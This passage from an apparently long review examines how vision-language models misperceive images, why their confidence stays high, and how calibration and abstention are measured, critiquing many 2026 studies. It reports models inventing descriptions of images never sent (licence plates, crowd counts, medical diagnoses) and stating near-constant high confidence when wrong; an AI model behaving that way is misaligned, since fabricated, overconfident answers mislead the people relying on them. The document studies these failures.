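Famous illusions allow a different test, because a model can answer correctly from memory. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles seem unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Many texts explain that the two are equal. Redrawing one of these two circles so that it is plainly bigger makes the memorised answer wrong.

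In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 such illusions and tested 15 models. They also made control pictures without the surrounding circles or other misleading elements, so that nothing in them would suggest the illusion. Each model had to answer two opposite questions, such as whether the circles are the same and whether they are different, and got credit only if both answers were right.

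To separate memory from poor vision, they compared how far accuracy fell in each case:

R = drop from original to altered illusions ÷ drop from original to altered controls

For GPT-5 the drops were 87.3 and 44.3 points, so R is 1.97. A value well above 1 suggests that memory makes things worse, while a value below 1 suggests that the model has trouble even without the illusion.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
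|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

The result for GPT-5 is strong evidence of override, because the model did far better on the altered controls than on the altered illusions. But it still got almost half of the altered controls wrong, even though they contain no illusion it could have remembered. The low values of R are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 22.4% of the original illusions right, so its accuracy couldn't fall much further, whatever the cause.

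Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64.0 points on the altered pictures but fell by 84.3 on the originals. They take the rise as a sign that memory had been suppressing the model's visual ability. But the same pattern would appear if the model had just switched its answer from "the same" to "different". If it had actually compared the circles, it should have kept most of its accuracy on the originals.

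### Which account fits which failure

The evidence favours different accounts for different failures, including some from earlier sections:

| Failure | Best-fitting account | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an event between two frames | Early loss | The input doesn't contain the event |
| Miscounting tiny or touching objects | Early loss, probably | Accuracy depends on size and crowding |
| Miscounting a few stones or plain shapes | Misreading | Probes find the objects, and retraining the output layer helps |
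| Giving a five-legged dog four legs | Override, with some misreading | Most errors are the usual number, but small models also miscount rectangles |
| Giving the wrong time for an action | Misreading, in part | The same models often find the action when asked yes or no |
| Misjudging the view from another position | None of the three | Objects' positions are readable, but the model doesn't rotate the scene |
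| Choosing the wrong dot in the Watanabe illusion | Misreading, or a default answer | The encoder retains the angle |
| Keeping the memorised answer to an altered illusion | Override in GPT-5, unclear in others | Only some models do much worse on illusions than on controls |

Misreading is the least precise of the three accounts because it covers two different failures. The model may represent the correct total but output the wrong number, or it may represent every object but never add them up. A new output layer might be enough to fix the first failure, but to fix the second, the model would have to learn to count.

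### Why closed models may differ

All the probes and changes to activations in these studies involved open models, most with no more than 32 billion parameters. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, outside researchers can only compare behaviour and infer from it where errors arise.

Open and closed models behave similarly on altered objects. In CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, much like those of the open models, and the best open model did better than both closed ones on the altered pictures. Override therefore probably occurs in both groups. Model families differ on altered illusions, so a researcher who looked for the cause inside a Qwen model might find poor vision, whereas GPT-5's main problem is memory.

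Misreading of small numbers is the finding least likely to carry over to the best closed models. Qwen3-VL-32B failed on boards with 15 stones, but the best closed models answer over 90% of Roboflow's everyday counting questions correctly, including some with around 20 objects. They may have learned to turn what they register into the right number, or they may reason before they answer. Most of the experiments above switched reasoning off or examined the model just before a short answer, so they provide little evidence about a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

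## What a model's confidence is, and why it stays high when the model misperceives

Somebody who asks a model how many dogs are in a photograph can't run a probe on it. They have to judge from the answer how sure the model is, and "confidence" can mean four different things. Suppose a model counts ten dogs where there are nine:

| Kind of confidence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | The answer contains no hedges | "There are ten dogs." |
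| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | "90%" |
| Token-probability confidence | The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer | 55% for "10", 40% for "9" |
| Agreement | The share of repeated tries that end in the same answer | "Ten" in six of ten tries |

Claude's flat answer of "ten" comes from Albert's test, but the numbers in the other rows are invented. They illustrate how an answer can sound certain even when the model was close to answering "nine".

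If the model answers immediately and the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, token probability matches agreement across repeated tries, so a word with a probability of 55% turns up in about 55 of 100 tries. If the model reasons first, token probability can be high even when agreement is low. Once the model has written "that makes ten dogs", the final "10" is almost certain, even if the next try ends in nine. Many tests also make the software always pick the most probable word. Every try then gives the same answer, so agreement doesn't measure the model's confidence.

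A model can be confident in any of these ways and still be wrong. For example, models kept repeating wrong answers about altered pictures and gave wrong timestamps with high token probabilities.

### Blurred, compressed and darkened photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, named the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options for each. Ferdous tested them on each photograph clean and in 18 damaged versions, with six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and lost resolution) at three strengths. The models got 99% and 97% of the clean photographs right, so most of the additional errors on damaged ones are probably perceptual rather than failures to know the dish.

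Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM rarely gave a number at all. For token-probability confidence, Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the *T* pieces of text that make up the answer:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) ÷ T

If "spring" has a probability of 0.60 and "rolls" 0.98, the average is 0.79. Averaging somewhat overstates the model's confidence in long names, because their later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

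The table gives the AUROC of both measures for Qwen2-VL. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Photographs | Wrong answers (of about 100) | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Slightly dark | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Heavily compressed | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
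| Heavily blurred | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous concludes that the model has information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The evidence is weaker than the AUROCs suggest. Ferdous calls token probability's advantage over stated confidence statistically robust in four conditions, but in three of them the model made only about one error. The AUROC of 0.92 for clean photographs therefore means that a single wrong answer had a lower token probability than 92% of the right ones. The conditions with 5 to 13 errors are better evidence, and token probability did better there too. On the very dark photographs, where the model made most of its errors, neither measure separated right answers from wrong ones well.

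The sequel, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), is more convincing. Ferdous repeated the test with three versions of Qwen2-VL: the 2-billion-parameter model, the same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and a compressed 7-billion-parameter model. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98 respectively, while stated confidence had only 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69. On the very dark photographs, the largest model made about 20 errors, and its token probabilities had an AUROC of at least 0.89.

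Ferdous also set a threshold at which this model would answer 90% of the clean photographs. At the same threshold, it answered only 39% of the very dark ones, and all of those answers were right. Its token probabilities evidently depended on how much was visible in the photograph.

The sequel reports that the gap between the two measures grows with model size, from 0.19 to 0.29. This holds only for the compressed models. The uncompressed small model had a gap of 0.39.

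The sequel also casts doubt on the worst result of the first study. The uncompressed small model got 60% of the very dark photographs right in the sequel, compared with 22% in the first study, apparently with the same pictures and the same darkening. The sequel counted right answers as correct even when they weren't in the requested format, and the first study may have marked some such answers wrong.

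### Describing images that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about pictures without sending the pictures. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 such questions across 20 image categories, for example "What is the license plate number shown?" They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing picture without expressing doubt. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence, most gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

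Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate number as "BYR 3342" and the state as Texas, and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The exact rates depend on a broad definition of a mirage. GPT-5 graded the answers and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed doubt, so an answer with only general information would also have counted. The rates also come from tests through the developer interface. In the ordinary chat apps, the models noticed the missing picture more often, until Asadi and colleagues added a line saying that one file was attached. That line misleads the model, but something similar could happen when an upload fails.

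Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. The diagnoses varied from run to run, with heart attack and melanoma among the most common. Asking several times could therefore have exposed a problem that was not apparent from a single, confidently worded answer.

They then ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input:

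mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. Guessing explains only part of this. On yes/no questions, a model that gets 80% right with images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 62.5%. But on the four-option questions in MMMU-Pro, where guessing would get 25% right, GPT-5.1 got 48% without images and 76% with them.

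A small text-only model, trained on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, beat both the leading models and the average radiologist on that benchmark. This shows that a model can learn to infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions. The result is only weak evidence of how the leading models work, since they hadn't had this training.

GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt included a sentence with the information that the image was missing and a request for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that mirages involve a different process from guessing. They may be right, but the added sentence also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still included instructions to use the image.

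Finally, they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On what remained of MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among the five options would get 20%. The low score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 ignored the images, because the filter kept only questions it had got wrong without them. If it had ignored them, it would have scored close to zero.

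### Looking for mirages in the activations

A model might also ignore an image that is there. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. They compared these with answers to questions that the model had declined to answer without the image. They paired reworded versions of the same question that had received different labels, so that the label couldn't be inferred from the topic.

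Linear probes on the main activations of each layer told the two groups apart with 57% to 75% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. A classifier given only the text of the answers got 45% to 67%. The activations therefore carry some information about mirages beyond the wording of the answers, but not much. The vision encoder carried no detectable information about mirages.

Another probe reached 97% by using the difference between the activations with and without the image. That result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the answers with and without the image, and this probe compares the activations behind those same answers.

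Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of something the image doesn't show. To separate them, they measured how much the question alone helps a model find the right answer:

index = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

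For Ovis, the index was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, it was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, and Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that the mirages there come mainly from false internal images. They didn't alter any activations to test this, and probes can do better on one benchmark for many other reasons.

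### Four proposed causes

Researchers have proposed at least four reasons why models sound sure when they shouldn't. Two of them rest almost entirely on studies of text:

| Proposed cause | Evidence from pictures | Evidence from text |
|---|---|---|
| Training seldom includes "I cannot tell" | Indirect: instructions and training can make models abstain | Not covered here |
| Grading rewards guesses | None | Benchmark rules and tests with stated scoring |
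| Human raters prefer assurance | None about the raters | Overconfidence rises after preference training |
| Confidence depends on the question, not the image | Direct: tests with missing or damaged images | Doesn't apply |

### Few examples of "I cannot tell"

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested eleven VLMs with questions they wrote about ordinary photographs. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the photograph. When asked these unanswerable questions directly, the eight open models declined only 11.4% of them on average, and the three closed models 16.3%. When asked instead whether the questions were answerable, the open models correctly said no to 78.0% of them and the closed models to 94.9%. He and Chen suggest that this gap may arise because nearly every question in the training data comes with an answer, which gives models little practice at declining.

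The closed models' 94.9% rejection rate on unanswerable questions overstates how well they recognize them, because they also rejected 31.6% of the answerable questions. Their judgments were still right 81.7% of the time overall. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a simple measure of the activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90 while the model was answering directly, so the model had the relevant information but didn't use it in its answers.

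Instructions can make a model refuse more often when an image lacks the evidence to answer a question. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three open models questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of them with no added instruction, and 65.5% when told before the question to refuse if the image lacked evidence. An instruction about harmful requests raised the refusal rate by only 6.3 points, but a vague instruction to refuse whatever "should not be answered" raised it by 30.9 points, so some of the effect probably comes from permission to refuse rather than from checking the evidence.

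The main objection is that neither study counted how often "I cannot tell" appears in training data. He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to first decide whether to answer, which raised its share of correct decisions from 57% to 86%. This shows that training can improve the behaviour, but it doesn't show that a lack of examples caused it. Suresh and colleagues found that training increased refusals more than instructions did, but sometimes led models to refuse and answer in the same reply.

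How models respond to poor evidence may also depend on what is wrong with it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste found that three leading VLMs abstained when evidence was absent but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. Their finding on absent evidence seems to conflict with the mirages. Different prompts may explain this, since a single added instruction greatly raised the mirage rate.

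### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are like students who lose nothing for a wrong answer and so should never leave a blank. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on such tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

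A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proposes telling the model the scoring rule and giving it *t* points for abstaining. The model should then answer only if its confidence *p* is greater than *t*. For example, if abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model that is 60% sure there are nine dogs should abstain. Deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer and giving none for abstaining creates the same incentive.

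Their evidence comes from text. Of ten prominent evaluations they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers a factual question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four models they tested, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When they stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores.

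Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller models hardly respond to such rules. Across 12 versions of open text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a line that allowed the reply "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. This result is stronger evidence against the remedy than against the proposed cause, because past grading could have taught a model to guess even if it can't follow a new scoring rule in its prompt.

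The more serious weakness is that the argument explains why a model answers, but not why it reports 90% confidence. A grader that scores only the answer does not reward the model for overstating its confidence.

It is also unclear how well the argument applies to pictures. The same incentive exists there, since HumanSightBench gives full credit if any of three tries is right. But Kalai and colleagues' mathematical results on unavoidable errors mainly concern facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, whereas the number of dogs is visible in the photograph. Their closest example to a perceptual error is letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten tries when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute this to models receiving text in chunks instead of letters, a cause more like the loss of detail in image patches than like grading.

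### Raters who prefer assurance

Developers also train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, and that the reward model, which is trained to predict their ratings, therefore often scores confident answers higher. Training can then reward a model more for sounding sure than for expressing doubt.

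Moon's results fit this. On multiple-choice text questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 9.3 points larger after preference training than after the preceding stage, in which models learn from example answers. But this compares successive versions of related models and doesn't separate the effect of raters preferring confident answers from the other effects of preference training. Ferdous also cites a contrary finding by Tian and colleagues that, after training on human feedback, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than estimates from its token probabilities.

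The closest evidence on images comes from Suresh and colleagues, who used preference training to make models refuse more often. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce caution, depending on which answers it rewards. None of these studies tested whether raters prefer "There are ten dogs" to "About ten, but some overlap".

### Confidence that depends on the question

The remaining explanation is that a model produces the confidence that usually goes with a question, whatever the image shows. Asadi and colleagues suggest this could arise because the model is trained to produce the right answer, and if the question makes that answer likely enough, the model can learn to give it without using the image.

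The mirages are the best evidence for this, because the models answered without any image. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence of almost 90% on very dark photographs is also consistent with it, and so is the finding in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) that VLMs' stated confidence hardly depends on the reasoning written before it.

But a number that never changes may be a stock reply. Ferdous asked the same kind of question about every dish, so the test can't show whether the stated confidence depends on the question or is "90" by default. Asking easy and hard questions about the same photograph would help tell these apart. The explanation also doesn't fit token probabilities, which fell in the larger Qwen2-VL when the photographs got darker, so it may apply only to the confidence that models state in words.

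### When models doubt what they saw

Models don't always sound sure. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about visual illusions and oddities such as a hand with six fingers. People got 93.3% right and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 69.2%.

Hou and colleagues read the written reasoning of several models and found that it often expressed doubt. Some models described the picture correctly, added remarks such as "I'm a bit uncertain", and then chose the answer that common knowledge would suggest. Others kept going back over their reasoning with "wait", "but" and "no". This is evidence against the view that models are simply too confident, because these models doubted the right answer and would have done better to trust what they had first described.

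These observations come from selected examples, and Hou and colleagues don't count how often a model's reasoning led it to abandon a correct observation. They trace most errors to an initial misperception, so this is probably not the most common mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.0% without the request and 54.9% or 54.3% with it, depending on the wording.

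Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained almost 15 points on motion illusions, but Hou and colleagues found that it was relying on the general knowledge that still images don't move. A text-only version of GPT-4 Turbo got 88% of the motion-illusion questions right.

Every question in VIA-Bench includes the option "Not Sure", which is never correct. Hou and colleagues included it to measure uncertainty, but a model that chooses it scores no better than one that guesses wrong. Models must answer with a single letter, which hides any doubt in their reasoning. A user who sees only "B" can't tell whether the model reached it immediately or after switching answers several times.

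## How calibration is measured on perceptual tasks

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers mostly use three measures, which can give different results for the same model.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width. It compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

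ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The **Brier score** skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = Σ (c − y)² ÷ number of answers

**AUROC** ignores how high the confidence is and looks only at the order. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

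AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

Suppose a model counts the objects in ten pictures and gets four counts right. Its scores depend on what it says about its confidence:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
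| 40% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 90% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model that assigns 40% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the six wrong counts. All 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model that assigns either 95% or 85% has the worst ECE in the table, but a user who rechecked every answer below 90% would catch every mistake. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right, so developers can also use the score as a training reward.

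Expected calibration error (ECE) is unreliable on small tests. Suppose a model always reports 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time in the long run, so it is perfectly calibrated. On ten-question tests, it would get exactly four answers right only a quarter of the time, and its ECE would average 0.12 through chance alone.

### Near misses, wild misses and ranges

All three measures treat each answer as either right or wrong, so they suit multiple-choice questions better than questions with numerical answers. If a picture contains 106 rings, "105" and "16" are both wrong, and a model that was 90% sure of either gets the same penalty.

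One remedy is to accept answers that are close enough. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) reports counting accuracy with a tolerance of one, two or more objects. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test in which models explore indoor scenes, reports how many distance estimates fall within 25% of the truth. When the models received all the views they needed, GPT-6.1 Sol managed this 89% of the time and Claude Opus 84%. A tolerance can hide a bias, however. Of the 23 models in the test, 20 typically underestimated distances, and having all the views didn't cure this. (Mean relative accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, but it says nothing about confidence.)

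The alternative is to ask for a range, such as "Give a range that you are 95% sure contains the true number." If the model is well calibrated, 95% of its ranges contain the truth. This share is the **coverage**. A model could reach full coverage by always answering "between zero and a million", so a good score must also penalise width. The Winkler score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

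Winkler score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the truth

Lower scores are better. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so each ring between the range and the true count adds 40 points. If there are 106 rings, a range of 90 to 110 scores 20, a range of 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000, and a range of 50 to 60 scores 10 + 40 × 46 = 1,850.

In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus for 95% ranges on 13 hard counting questions, such as how many birds are in a flock of 250 to 280. The ranges were too narrow. But these models are now very old, and with 13 questions, one more miss lowers the share of ranges that contain the true count by almost eight points.

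Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow in tasks without pictures. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% ranges for rough numerical estimates contained the true value only 65% of the time. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting test, 90% ranges contained the true value 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. In *CausalDS* (2026), a data-analysis test, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value only 46% of the time. Across twelve models in that test, most of the ranges that missed had roughly the right centre but were too narrow. Models probably don't do much better when counting birds in pictures, but this is a guess.

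**Conformal prediction** can correct a model's ranges without changing the model. Researchers collect questions with known answers, measure how much each of the model's ranges would have to widen to include the true answer, and then widen all new ranges by an amount that would have been enough for, say, 95% of the known questions. In Epstein and colleagues' test, this raised the ranges' coverage to 99% and improved the Winkler score by 54%. The chosen coverage is guaranteed only on average, not for each kind of question, and only if the new questions resemble the known ones.

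*Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) applied conformal prediction to photographs of pavements, using field measurements as the ground truth. Coverage reached the target level for all four models and all four attributes. But the spread of a model's repeated answers was a poor measure of its uncertainty. For example, a model's estimates of a pavement's width could all lie between 1.2 and 1.3 metres when the true width is 1.8 metres.

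### Stated confidence on general benchmarks

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked models to reason step by step about images and videos and to end with an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Here are accuracy and ECE for four of them on MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), two parts of VideoMMMU (educational videos) and MathVista (mathematics with pictures):

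| Model | MMMU-Pro | Video: perception | Video: adaptation | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7%, 0.047 | 74.6%, 0.073 | 41.7%, 0.092 | 50.0%, 0.242 |
| o1 | 70.4%, 0.245 | 72.7%, 0.204 | 40.3%, 0.470 | 46.7%, 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0%, 0.321 | 74.9%, 0.225 | 40.8%, 0.549 | 47.9%, 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8%, 0.392 | 80.0%, 0.161 | 44.3%, 0.443 | 49.9%, 0.466 |

These numbers can also be used to estimate roughly how confident the models were. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. For GPT-4.1, the sum is between 96% and 97% in all four columns, although its accuracy ranges from 41% to 75%. It apparently reported about 97% confidence whatever the question. Its ECE is therefore lower on the perception questions because it got more of them right, which isn't evidence that it judges its own perception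 better.

For o3, the sum falls from 82% on the video perception questions to 51% on the adaptation questions, so its confidence did drop when the questions got harder. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to its ability to "think with images", meaning it can work with the picture while it reasons. That is hard to establish from two models with this ability, o3 and o4-mini, since both are from OpenAI and newer than most of the others. And o4-mini's ECE on MathVista was 0.388, not far below that of the models without the ability.

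Models also received the same problems as pictures or as text, for example a function as a graph or as an equation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE was 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text. Part of this gap probably comes from accuracy, since a model that always reports 95% confidence looks better calibrated on whichever version it answers more accurately. o3's ECE was lower with pictures (0.037) than with text (0.081).

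Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365 when it was prompted to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description before answering. But its accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which accounts for about half of the improvement in ECE.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that when models reasoned before answering, the ECE of their token probabilities usually got worse, in one case rising from 0.047 to 0.200, but the ECE of agreement between repeated answers improved in all sixteen comparisons. Whether reasoning appears to help or harm calibration can therefore depend on which kind of confidence a test reports.

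### TRAPSBench: videos without an answer

Abstention tests don't ask for a number. They check whether a model declines to answer when it can't know. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to build 1,404 pairs of questions about videos. One question in each pair has an answer and the other doesn't:

- In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in one of the two videos.
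- In 500 pairs, one video stops before a chaotic process has finished, such as dice tumbling or a ball dropping through pegs.
- In the other 702 pairs, both videos are intact, but one question is faulty. It may ask about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear, for instance.

Their score, PECS, combines accuracy on the answerable questions with the difference between two abstention rates:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable questions − abstention on answerable ones)

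GPT-5 Pro got 72% of the answerable questions right. It abstained on 18% of the unanswerable questions and 0.7% of the answerable ones, so its score is about 0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007), or 0.12. A model that always or never abstains scores 0.

Pramono and colleagues tested sixteen models, first without mentioning abstention and then with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. These are five of them:

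| Model | Abstains, no instruction | Abstains, instructed | PECS, no instruction | PECS, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

No model scored above 0.292 without the instruction or above 0.568 with it. The sixteen don't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

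When the models weren't told that they could decline to answer, they seldom presented their wrong answers as guesses, even though guessing may have been reasonable. In samples of about 100 such answers from each of six models, 87% to 99% described events that weren't in the video.

Half of the test consists of faulty questions, which models notice more easily than missing visual evidence. In an earlier run of the evaluation, with somewhat different overall rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of the faulty questions about chaotic scenes but on only 6.5% of the cut-off videos. The overall score therefore overstates how well the models do on perception.

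Pramono and colleagues conclude that the models detect that evidence is missing but don't express it. Linear probes in Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on one part of the benchmark and tested on another, separated answerable from unanswerable cases with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.91. This held even for cases where the model invented an answer. The researchers chose the best layer for each test after seeing the results, which raises these numbers somewhat. When they pushed the activations towards "unanswerable", abstention on answerable questions rose from 11% to 54%. Without the instruction in the prompt, the same push had almost no effect.

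This is good evidence that the model has a usable signal for when information is missing. It doesn't show that perception is fine, although the paper's conclusion suggests that it is. The best models still got 28% of the answerable questions wrong, so even perfect abstention would give them a PECS of only 0.72.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with thinking (0.292) than without (0.199), but the thinking version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary one (0.180 against 0.246), even though its reasoning often included expressions of doubt.

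### Permission to answer "unknown"

Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, studied abstention on still images. They asked models to sort 3,000 photographs into ten categories, such as dog or automobile, and to answer "unknown" if no category fitted. None of the categories fitted 1,200 of the photographs. GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" for 97.4% of these, and 96.4% of its "unknown" answers were correct.

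The same instruction worked badly on heart traces. The models had to classify 1,000 real traces as normal or abnormal and reject 500 pictures of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected every picture of random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, which implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real traces. It would still score 100% if the only measure were the share of random-line pictures rejected.

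When photographs were damaged by noise or blur, letting models abstain made their remaining answers much more accurate. It barely helped on galaxy images, even though volunteers had disagreed about the shapes of many of these galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick had each model write 20 captions per image and measured how much the captions differed. The captions varied more as photographs got noisier, but not as galaxies got more ambiguous. They think the models know too little about galaxies to notice the ambiguity, which fits the results. The newest models in the study date from February 2025, and for some of them the wording of the instruction made a large difference.

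### VL-Calibration: confidence in seeing and in reasoning

A single confidence score can't show whether a model doubts what it saw or what it concluded from it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give two scores. The model describes the picture, reasons about it, and then rates its confidence in each part from 0 to 10. The software rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them with the harmonic mean:

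combined confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning ÷ (seeing + reasoning)

The lower score has more influence on the combined confidence. If the model's confidence is 90% in its reasoning but only 30% in its perception, the combined confidence is 45%, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%.

Training rewards right answers and uses the Brier score to penalise combined confidence that doesn't match the outcome. Confidence in seeing needs a target of its own, but nobody had labelled the model's descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate how certain the model's perception is:

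visual certainty = log(change when most of the picture is hidden) − log(entropy)

The first term measures how much hiding 80% of the picture changes the model's word probabilities. If they hardly change, the model probably wasn't using the picture. A description counts as certain if it depends on the picture and has low entropy, meaning the model put most of the probability on a few words. On 1,500 descriptions graded by Gemini 3 Pro, this estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which makes it a useful but noisy target.

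The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 questions and tested it on thirteen benchmarks, adding one part of the method at a time:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| One confidence score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
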